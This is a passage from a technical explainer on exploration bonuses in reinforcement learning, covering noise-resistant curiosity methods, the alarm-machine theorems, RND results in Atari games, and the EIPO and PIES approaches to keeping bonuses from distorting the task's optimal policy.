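where "error" is the mean squared error. On the TV, both terms have the same average once the model has settled, so the bonus averages zero without any estimate of v. If retraining halves the error on some other transition, the bonus there is log 2, or about 0.69. Because the formula uses logarithms, a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 earns the same as a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0002. The size of the bonus therefore says little about how much the improvement matters, to the model or to the task.

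Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the model, that information gain is at most a constant times this bonus, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The inequality still allows one transition to have a larger bonus than another but a smaller information gain, so it doesn't establish that the bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain, as they describe it.

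On the digit pairs, LPM's bonus fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400, and until then it differed between the two kinds. Hou and colleagues also compared LPM with several other bonuses in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, without task reward and over ten runs each. LPM had the best results in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 places on average when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. They claim that LPM also led in the noise-free maze, but their reported averages put it at about 1,269, just behind the 1,276 of EDT, a bonus for distance from the states already seen in the episode.

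Another test measured the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent visited in MountainCar, where the agent drives a car in a valley. In the noisy version, one extra action freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. In the table, EME is another bonus based on distances between states, and ensemble disagreement rewards transitions for which several separately trained models make different predictions.

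| Bonus | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features goes from nearly the best result to the worst when noise is added, as one would expect when the agent controls the noise. LPM's coverage falls least, but four of the other six methods cover more than it does without noise, so it gives up some ordinary exploration for its resistance. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each figure comes from five runs and LPM's had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. AMA does badly even without noise, but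 Hou and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and AMA may need settings that they did not find.

### Disagreement between models

Ensemble disagreement resists noise. Several networks trained on the same data make different predictions where data are scarce, but once the agent has seen a random transition many times, they all predict the same average. Their disagreement then disappears, although each network's prediction error remains.

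Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, add a correction for repetition. Their agent plans by imagining paths of 15 steps inside a learned model of the environment. Ordinary disagreement gives full credit to every step of such a path, even if all 15 steps probe the same gap in the agent's knowledge. Conditional information gain (CIG) instead gives step t the bonus

log(D + f − R)

D is the disagreement at that step, R is the part of D that earlier steps on the same path already account for, and f is a constant that reflects the noise level. Suppose D is 1 at two successive steps and f is 0.1. If the networks disagree about unrelated things at the two steps, R is 0 and the bonus at the second step is log 1.1, or 0.10. If they disagree in exactly the same way, R is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and the bonus is log 0.19, or −1.66.

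Joseph and colleagues tested CIG against six other bonuses on twelve tasks, five of which had a noisy TV that responds to the agent's actions. They gave no task reward during training, to measure exploration alone. In the three MiniGrid tasks with a TV, agents trained with RND, ICM or E3B hardly ever completed the task. Only agents trained with CIG or plain ensemble disagreement completed it an appreciable number of times, and those trained with CIG did so more often. But on one MiniGrid task without a TV, a bonus for spreading visits evenly over states led to about twice as many successes as CIG, and on a button puzzle with a TV, E3B multiplied by ensemble disagreement did best.

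Both ensemble methods are immune to the TV only after their networks have seen enough of the noise to agree on its average. Joseph and colleagues call both methods immune by construction, but in their maze for a four-legged robot, adding a TV reduced coverage with plain disagreement.

Another way to avoid rewarding noise is to have no separate bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent trained to reach one known goal state. The agent heads for states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. Training lowers this similarity for states along failed paths, which sends the agent elsewhere, and raises it for states along a successful path. This exploration doesn't depend on prediction error, so unpredictability as such is not rewarded. The similarity still acts as an implicit reward,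 and it can mislead the agent. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal.

### Why a noise-proof bonus can still outbid the task

A bonus can resist noise without being policy-invariant. A noise-resistant bonus goes to zero where there is nothing to learn. Elsewhere, AMA, LPM and CIG are all designed to give a larger total bonus to the path that teaches the agent more, so they fail the equal-total test.

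Consider again the agent one move from a goal worth 1. In place of the TV there is an unfamiliar side room, which the agent could learn to predict perfectly. Suppose that for t steps the room gives a weighted bonus of b per step, after which the agent is back where it started. Going straight to the goal is worth 1, and visiting the room first is worth

b(1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) + γ^t

This exceeds 1 whenever b is greater than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, b = 0.05 and t = 50, the detour is worth about 2.6, but it lowers the discounted task reward from 1 to 0.61. The calculation involves no noise, so even a perfect noise filter would not change it.

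A noise filter limits how long the distortion lasts. Without one, the TV's bonus is permanent, so the best policy for task reward plus bonus may ignore the task however long training continues. The side room gives a bonus only until the model has learned it. In a small, fixed environment, the agent eventually runs out of things to learn and its incentives again match the task's, as they do with a lifelong count bonus. In a very large environment, or one that endlessly generates new levels, this may not happen within any realistic amount of training.

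Errors in the noise estimate can distort the task too. If AMA's σ̂² is too high, the bonus for a random transition is negative on average, and the agent has a reason to avoid it even when the route to the goal leads through it. CIG can also distort the task, because when all the networks agree, D and R are zero and every step earns log f, which is −2.3 for f = 0.1. Such a constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the agent can end episodes early, a negative constant favours ending them and a positive one favours prolonging them. Joseph and colleagues' experiments could not show this effect because they had no task reward.

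Hou and colleagues combined LPM with task reward in Atari games with a noisy idle action. The noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in UpNDown, while EME, the strongest method on the normal version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score. But LPM's bonus is multiplied by a weight and added to the extrinsic reward, and the theorem about information gain does not determine which policies are optimal for the sum. Preserving the task's optimal policies requires a further step, such as fading the bonus out or converting curiosity into a potential.

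### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that an agent that fully maximises an exploration bonus still may not explore well. The paper demonstrates this in an environment small enough to work out the best policy for several bonuses exactly.

A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, the agent immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then switches off. In *play* mode, the agent gets no such information, but the display stays on. From then on, display readings alternate with alarm readings. When the display is on, it shows a digit that depends on which of two buttons the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin toss. In both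 modes, the agent hears the alarm if it rings. There is no task reward.

Viteri and colleagues compare inspecting with playing by asking whether an agent could use the record from one to simulate the record it would have collected from the other. An agent that inspected can simulate playing by copying the alarm readings and tossing coins for the colours, since it knows the rule of the display. But an agent that played cannot work out the answer that inspection would have given, because after any finite silence the alarm may still ring later or may never ring, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both cases. Inspection is therefore strictly better for exploration. A policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2.

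The machine has four possible readings, 0 to 3. The count-based bonus for a reading is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often that reading has appeared so far. After inspection, every reading is 0 except possibly two, the initial answer and the ring of the alarm. Seeing the same reading H times earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√H, or about 2√H. An agent that plays and always presses the second button sees 0 about half the time and 2 or 3 the other half. Even if 2 and 3 counted as a single reading, it would earn about 2 × 2√(H/2), or 2.8√H. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon H of 64 steps or more, all the best policies skip inspection. At 64 steps, they show that inspecting earns at most 18, while always pressing the second button earns at least 18.2.

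The bonus for each label fades here as a lifelong count bonus should. The problem is that the display has more labels to count.

Suppose the bonus measures surprise, defined as −log₂ of the probability that an ideal forecaster gave to the reading. The forecaster starts with even odds on whether the alarm will ever ring, and if it does ring, each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. The first reading then has an expected surprise of 2 bits in either mode. After that, each display reading adds 1 bit in play mode, because of the coin toss, and nothing after inspection. The alarm readings are also at least as surprising to an agent that did not inspect, so play earns more for every discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the coin tosses add a discounted total of about 50 bits, while the total uncertainty about the alarm is 2 bits. Viteri and colleagues prove the same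 result for a second measure of surprise, based on squared probabilities.

The **empowerment** bonus measures how much the agent's actions influence a later observation. It is the greatest amount of information that a sequence of n actions can carry about the reading at its end. In play mode the agent controls the digit, so empowerment is 1 bit whenever the sequence ends on a display reading. After inspection the display is off and the buttons don't affect the alarm, so empowerment is zero. For every n, the best policies again always skip inspection, whether one discounts the bonuses or averages them over the long run.

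### Information gain, and how one adds it up

The coin tosses give no information gain, because they don't change the agent's beliefs about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspection is the only optimal first choice for maximizing total information gain, either over any fixed number of steps or over an endless run with any discount factor below 1.

Without discounting, the preference disappears, because every policy gains the full 2 bits over an endless run. Inspection gives the agent 1 bit at once and, on average, 1 more as it listens for the time of the ring, while play gives it both bits gradually through listening. After ten silent alarm readings, the probability that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025, and the average uncertainty approaches zero as the agent keeps listening. But if the alarm is set for a time the agent hasn't reached, the agent still can't tell whether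 it will ring, which inspection would have revealed. The undiscounted total is the same for inspection and play because it is an average over all possible delays and doesn't depend on when the agent gains the knowledge.

How a bonus measures a change in belief also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four random bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain correctly gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. A bonus equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for learning all four bits together, but 1 for each bit learned separately. The second option therefore earns 3, so the agent gets a larger bonus for learning fewer bits one at a time.

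Viteri and colleagues also prove that the undiscounted total of information gain always ranks a strictly better exploration policy higher, provided that the number of possible environments is finite and the agent gives each of them a nonzero initial probability. They construct another score that does this for any set of possible environments, but they show that no algorithm can compute it in general. They report that AI assistants helped formulate and prove these results, though the arguments for the alarm are short enough to check by hand.

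The theorems apply to policies that maximise a bonus exactly. They do not predict how an agent behaves during training, when its estimates are poor and it tries actions partly at random. It may well choose inspection many times before it settles on play. Viteri and colleagues note that its training history can then contain evidence that its final policy would never collect.

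## Atari games: where a novelty bonus helps, where it hurts, and tuning its weight

For the alarm machine or a grid with one goal, we can calculate the best policies with and without a bonus and compare the two, but nobody can do this for an Atari game. Researchers can only compare the scores that agents reach after training with and without a bonus. As in MysteryPath, a difference in scores does not prove that the optimal policy changed.

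### Why random play rarely scores in Montezuma's Revenge

Much of the reputation of exploration bonuses comes from one game, Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms, and the first reward is for taking a key in the opening room. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to reach the key the player has to go down a ladder, jump to a pole and on to a raised platform, go down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. An agent that acts at random must do all of this by chance without dying.

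Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* contrasts this with the many games where simple exploration is enough because the rewards form a curriculum.

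Lucky finds do add up in a long training run. At one key per 500,000 steps, a run of 500 million steps contains about a thousand, and Burda and colleagues note that agents without special exploration methods can reliably reach about 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts took agents further. If a learned model gives a screen probability ρ before it trains on that screen once more, and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

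N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

With a model that records frequencies, the pseudo-count N̂ equals the true count. For example, a screen seen 10 times in 100 has ρ = 0.1 and ρ′ = 11/101, which gives N̂ = 10. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames.

### RND and its two critics

Burda and colleagues combined the RND bonus with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and uses a critic to judge which actions turned out better than expected. They trained one critic for the task reward and another for the bonus, and added the two estimates:

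V = V_task + V_bonus

This let them stop the task return at game over, as usual, while continuing the bonus return into the next game. (RND's record of novelty carries over between games in either case, because the network keeps its training.) If the bonus return also stopped at game over, an agent that failed a jump towards a secret room would appear to lose every future bonus, when it really loses only the time needed to get back. Burda and colleagues kept the cut-off for the task reward because an agent could otherwise collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

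The two critics can also use different discount factors. Raising the factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the factor for the bonus as well made them worse. Adding the second critic did not help by itself, since one critic did slightly better than two when both returns stopped at game over. Continuing the bonus return past game over increased the number of rooms explored but left the average score about the same. In either case the policy is still trained to maximize task value plus bonus value, so separate critics do not make the bonus policy-invariant.

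Burda and colleagues trained most agents for 1.97 billion frames. The table gives the agents' average final scores in six games with sparse rewards. The prediction-error agent had the same set-up as the RND agent but predicted random features of the next screen.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
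| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. One run visited all of them and completed the level once, for a best score of 17,500. Even agents that received no task reward consistently found more than half the rooms. But in Gravitar, Pitfall! and Solaris, RND made little or no difference.

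The prediction-error agent scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, far below the score with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found that the prediction-error agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. They used sticky actions, meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore can't predict which room the next screen will show, and its prediction error stays high. This is an unintended case of the noisy-TV problem, which RND avoids by using a fixed target.

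### Dancing with skulls

Once RND agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they often kept seeking out danger, a behavior Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. Danger may also be more attractive because the agent keeps earning bonuses after it dies.

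By that point the agent has little task reward within reach, so it may lose few points by dancing. Still, the dance shows that the bonus controls the agent's behaviour when the task reward runs out.

Elsewhere in the same game the bonus is too weak. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. To get there, the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward from opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that RND's bonus for saving keys is too small to offset this loss, so agents found the strategy only rarely, by chance. Raising the bonus weight might help with the doors, but it would also make the skull more attractive.

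### Sixty games instead of one

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the gains in Montezuma's Revenge carry over to other Atari games. All the experiments used Rainbow, which learns Q-values with a neural network, and changed only the exploration method. The bonuses were RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two models, CTS and PixelCNN.

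Ali Taïga and colleagues compared these bonuses with two methods that add no reward. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated Q. NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights. They first tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard practice, and trained each agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

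In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods averaged close to 5,000 points over five runs, with RND doing no better than the older pseudo-counts. All three scored well above ε-greedy and NoisyNets, while ICM scored only slightly above those two.

The advantage disappeared in the six other games classed as hard to explore: Freeway, Gravitar, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. ε-greedy did as well as every bonus in these games, and significantly better in Gravitar. In four easier games, RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy, and CTS pseudo-counts did worse in all but Seaquest. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others. Methods that did better in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the suite. Only NoisyNets improved significantly on ε-greedy.

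Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested whether poor tuning or too little training explained the bonuses' weak results. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the weights too high for other games, so they retuned CTS and RND on five easier ones. CTS's advantage in Seaquest grew from 120 to 140 per cent, but neither bonus did better in easy games outside those five. They also found no benefit in the hard games from extending training to 1 billion frames.

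This study tested the bonus formulas, not the complete RND agent. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they left out RND's other techniques, which Burda and colleagues had found critical to its final performance. The learning algorithm also affects how much a bonus helps. In Venture, PPO scored nothing without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, while Rainbow did about as well with ε-greedy as with any bonus.

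Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute the losses in easy games to bonuses "skewing the reward landscape". NoisyNets explores without changing the reward, so its record is consistent with this explanation. But the scores don't show whether the bonuses changed the optimal policy or slowed learning of the old one.

### EIPO's constraint

If a bonus helps in some games and hurts in others, a single weight for all of them is a poor compromise. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) proposed extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the weight automatically during training.

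A small map illustrates the problem. The agent gets a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a spot near the top. A corridor along the bottom contains objects whose positions change every episode, so RND keeps giving a bonus there. An agent trained on task reward plus bonus tends to explore the corridor and may never discover the spot at the top. In five training runs per method, this agent did worse than one trained without a bonus, and EIPO did best.

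The example does not show that the bonus changes the optimal policy. An agent that knew about the spot might well prefer its steady reward to anything in the corridor. Chen and colleagues describe the trap as a local maximum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists.

EIPO's formal goal does concern the optimal policy. Write J(π) for the expected discounted task reward of policy π, B(π) for its expected discounted bonus after weighting, and J* for the highest J that any policy achieves. The goal is to

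maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) = J*

All policies that satisfy the constraint have the same J, so the bonus can only affect which of the task's optimal policies the agent follows. If two routes to a goal are equally short, the agent can take the less familiar one, but it cannot take a route that is even one step longer.

The guarantee is weaker than strict policy invariance. Every solution is optimal for the task, but some of the task's optimal policies may not be solutions, because they earn less bonus. The constraint also applies only to the expected return from the starting states. In states the agent never reaches, a solution may choose bad actions, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the best actions in every state.

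### The price of falling short

To solve the problem, Chen and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, a standard technique known as Lagrangian duality:

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J(π) + B(π) + α(J(π) − J*) ]

The multiplier α is the price of each unit of task return by which the policy falls short of J*. Since αJ* doesn't depend on π, the policy maximises

(1 + α)J(π) + B(π)

This has the same effect as dividing the bonus weight by 1 + α.

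In the earlier example of a side room next to a goal worth 1, let γ = 0.99 and the weighted bonus be 0.05 per step. A visit of t steps earns 0.05(1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ) in bonus and reduces the task reward by (1 + α)(1 − γ^t). Going straight to the goal is better once 1 + α exceeds 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the agent ignores the room when α is above 4.

In practice J* is unknown. EIPO therefore trains two policies: a task policy on the task reward alone, and a mixed policy on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the bonus. The task policy's return stands in for J*. Training alternates between two stages:

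1. In the max stage, the task policy plays, and the algorithm uses the resulting data to improve the mixed policy on the penalised objective.
2. In the min stage, the mixed policy plays, and the algorithm uses its data to improve the task policy, which raises the return that the mixed policy has to match.

Switching after every round of training worked badly, so EIPO stays in each stage until the objective stops moving in the desired direction. At the end of each max stage, it updates the multiplier with a step size η:

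α ← α − η[ J(mixed policy) − J(task policy) ]

If the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives the task reward more weight. If the mixed policy earns more, α falls and the bonus has more influence.

In the corridor example, α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million. The early fall depends on the stand-in for J*. No policy can earn more than J*, so with the true value the bracket would never be positive and α could never fall. The constraint would also rule out any exploration that lowered the task return, so EIPO can explore more only because its target is initially too low.

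### Why the guarantee does not survive

The same stand-in removes the guarantee. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, point out that a policy satisfying the constraint is optimal if the task policy is optimal. But a bonus would be unnecessary if the task policy were already optimal. Early in Montezuma's Revenge, both policies may score zero, which satisfies the constraint and lets the mixed policy follow the bonus without restriction.

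EIPO also compares the two returns without measuring them directly. It estimates one policy's return from games that the other played, which is reliable only while the two policies behave similarly. Following PPO, it compares the probability of each action under the two policies and clips the ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1. If an action turned out well and the policy being updated is twice as likely to take it, the estimate counts it 1.1 times instead of twice. The derivation also assumes that the two policies are identical at the start of each max stage, but the algorithm does not enforce this.

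The multiplier α may also change too slowly to suppress the bonus. Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5, set its step size to 0.005, and clip the estimated difference in returns to ±0.05. If their code follows this description literally, one update changes α by at most 0.00025. Most training runs had 3,000 iterations, and α could change in at most 1,500 of them because the stages alternate. In those runs, the bonus would keep at least 53 per cent of its weight, because α could not rise above 0.875, whereas it has to exceed 4 in the side-room example.

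Chen and colleagues report that EIPO cannot turn the bonus off completely. Using ICM in place of RND lowered EIPO's score in the driving game Enduro. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM gave high bonuses for dying. EIPO reduced the damage but did not remove it.

### Results on 61 games

Chen and colleagues trained at least five agents per method in each of 61 Atari games. They measured how often a randomly chosen run of one method beat a randomly chosen run of another, counting a tie as half. Plain RND beat PPO without a bonus 49 per cent of the time, in line with Ali Taïga and colleagues' findings. EIPO beat plain RND 65 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 62 to 67). It won 59 per cent of the time against a version of RND whose bonus weight fell on a fixed schedule.

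The table gives average scores in six of the games. The "rescaled" column is for RND with task rewards divided by a running measure of their spread. EIPO uses the same rescaling.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, rescaled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
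| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |

Chen and colleagues contrast Montezuma's Revenge, where RND helps, with James Bond, where it lowers the agent's score by 70 per cent. EIPO does well in both games. RND with rescaled rewards does too, so most of the recovery in James Bond comes from the rescaling, not from EIPO's constraint. Star Gunner is better evidence for EIPO, which scores about three times as high there as rescaled RND.

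The scores in Montezuma's Revenge also depend on the training set-up. PPO without a bonus scored almost nothing here. Burda and colleagues trained it for five times as many steps, with a higher discount factor for the task reward, and it scored 2,497, slightly more than EIPO's score.

EIPO's average score was 9 per cent lower than that of PPO without a bonus in Crazy Climber and 13 per cent lower in Asterix, although Chen and colleagues claim that EIPO matched or beat PPO in every game. EIPO also lost some of RND's gains in the 30 games where they classed RND as better than no bonus, with a median score relative to PPO of 1.13, against 1.22 for RND. EIPO had the higher mean, 436 against 385, but nearly all of both figures comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where scores above 2,000 are divided by PPO's score of about 0.2.

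Chen and colleagues tested whether tuning could replace EIPO by trying five bonus weights for RND in each of six games. No weight helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. Exploration is easy in James Bond, yet agents with a high bonus weight outperformed agents with a very low one. The weight evidently also affects how well the agent learns, because if the bonus did harm only by changing the optimal policy, the lowest weight should have been the safest.

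### Later methods

Lee and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EIPO, replaced its constraint in a method called heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO). Their method covers any heuristic reward, meaning extra reward that reflects a designer's guess about how to do the task. Write H(π) for a policy's return from this reward and π_H for a policy trained on it alone. HEPO's goal is to

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

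The two policies each collect half of the data in every round, which removes EIPO's switching rule and its settings. Lee and colleagues argue that policy invariance is the wrong aim in practice, because it does not ensure that an agent trained with the extra reward will outperform one trained without it. This is a fair criticism of methods that guarantee only that the optimal policy stays the same, since agents rarely reach that policy in hard tasks.

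But HEPO's constraint gives little protection against an exploration bonus. In the TV example, a policy trained on the bonus alone watches the TV and earns no task reward, so the constraint is just J(π) ≥ 0, which every policy satisfies. Watching forever is worth 1.25 in bonus and entering the goal is worth 1, so HEPO's optimal policy still watches the TV. The constraint is better suited to heuristic rewards that already lead to reasonable task performance. Lee and colleagues tested it with such rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks, so their experiments do not replicate EIPO's Atari results.

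Other recent methods change the bonus or the policy that receives it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects the bonus so that, under assumptions about the learning algorithm, training converges to an optimal policy for the task. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains one or more exploratory policies, each on its own bonus and with two critics, one for that bonus and one for the task reward. The algorithm uses the task-reward critics to update a separate base policy, whose only objective is the task reward.

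## Keeping the bonus out of the final policy: fading it out or training two policies

A designer can use a bonus to guide the agent during training without making it part of the final policy's objective. One way is to reduce the bonus's influence to zero before training ends. Another is to train a second policy on task reward alone, using data collected by a policy that seeks the bonus. The best-known fading method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), came out of a failed attempt to turn any reward into a potential-based one.

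### Learning a potential from advice

Designers often know which actions they want to encourage but not which potential would do it. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Suppose the designer wants to encourage action a in state s, and sets Φ(s, a) to 1 and every other potential to 0. Taking a in s then gives −1, which discourages it.

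Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the agent learn the potential instead. Write g(s, a) for the reward the designer would like to add, which they call advice. The agent trains Φ as a value function on the negative of the advice, so that on average

Φ(s, a) = −g(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = g(s, a). Once the agent has learned the potential, the added reward therefore equals the advice on average. In the example, Φ(s, a) becomes −1, and taking a in s gives +1 as intended.

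Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that this preserves the optimal policy if the potential starts at zero. They tested it on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as plain extra reward got worse with training, because it found a loop that kept earning the extra reward. With the learned potential, the agent reached the goal sooner than one without advice. They also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, with advice to push the cart the way the pole leans. When all agents used the same discount factor, they kept the pole balanced late in training for 8,662 steps with the learned potential, 6,357 with the advice as plain reward and 5,115 without advice.

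### The missing correction

With an action-dependent potential, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s, a) after discounting, so they can change the Q-values of actions in the same state by different amounts. To recover the task's ranking of actions, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues worked out this correction for the start of training, when Φ is zero everywhere, and concluded that the agent could leave it out.

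Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is right only for the agent's very first step. At a later time t the sum begins with the current potential Φₜ, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

and the agent must add Φₜ, not the initial potential. The size of the error is easy to see once the potential has settled. Then −Φ is the total advice that the agent expects to collect, and Q′ is the task value plus the value of the advice, just as if the designer had added the advice directly. No method can reproduce an arbitrary reward and also preserve the optimal policy, because some rewards change it. The good result on the large grid must therefore come from how the agent learned during those 100 episodes, since in the long run both ways of giving the advice add the same reward on average.

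Behboudian and colleagues' counterexample is a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal gives 1 and ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.3, and the advice gives 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by entering it, but 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, by stepping away and back forever. With the advice as extra reward, the best policy therefore never enters the goal. Agents trained by the 2015 method did not converge to the task's optimal policy, even when Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random actions from 10 to 50 per cent. The agents did converge to it when the correct term was added back.

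However, the corrected method made agents learn more slowly with advice that pointed towards the goal than with no advice. For an encouraged action, Φ starts at zero and becomes more negative with training. If the agent's Q-value reflects a potential of −0.3 from earlier updates and the current potential is −0.5, the correction takes away 0.2 too much, so the agent avoids the recommended action.

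### PIES

Behboudian and colleagues then stopped adding advice to the reward. A PIES agent learns two value functions from the same experience: Q, from task reward alone, and A, from the advice alone. It normally takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. From then on the agent chooses by Q alone. (In the original notation A is −Φ.)

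On the four-square grid, PIES agents found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, and with good advice they learned slightly faster than agents without any. The bad advice is a mild test, however, because stepping away beats entering the goal only while ξ is above 0.91, given accurate values for both. Behboudian and colleagues also chose C to suit the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. On the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task, they gave only good advice, with C at 100 and 200. PIES learned faster there than the agent without advice and did better than the corrected 2015 method.

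A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that with a fixed schedule, the agent may spend too long on bad advice and too little on good advice.

### What fading preserves

Bahrpeyma's review accepts both the refutation of the 2015 method and PIES's guarantee that, under its stated conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even with misleading advice. The guarantee holds for almost any advice, because an influence that ends after a fixed number of episodes does not change the objective of the remaining training. It does not cover the agent's behaviour before the influence ends, and afterwards the agent still needs enough time and enough variety in its actions to learn what the task rewards.

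Exploration bonuses are usually added to the reward itself, and designers then fade the bonus weight β. This leaves the agent more to unlearn than PIES does, because its Q-values include past bonuses. In the earlier example of a noisy TV next to a goal worth 1, watching forever is worth 1.25 in bonus. When the bonus stops, a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99 multiplies its estimate for watching by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 at each update. After about 223 updates, the estimate falls to 1 and the agent enters the goal.

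This assumes that the agent has already learned what the goal is worth. If it has never entered the goal, its estimated value for watching falls towards zero, but the goal looks no more attractive, and the agent must again find the reward by chance. The bonus therefore has to last long enough for the agent to learn the goal's value, but end early enough to leave time for training on the task. In the Atari comparison described earlier, EIPO beat RND with a fading weight slightly less often than it beat plain RND, which is indirect evidence that fading helps.

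### One policy explores and another learns the task

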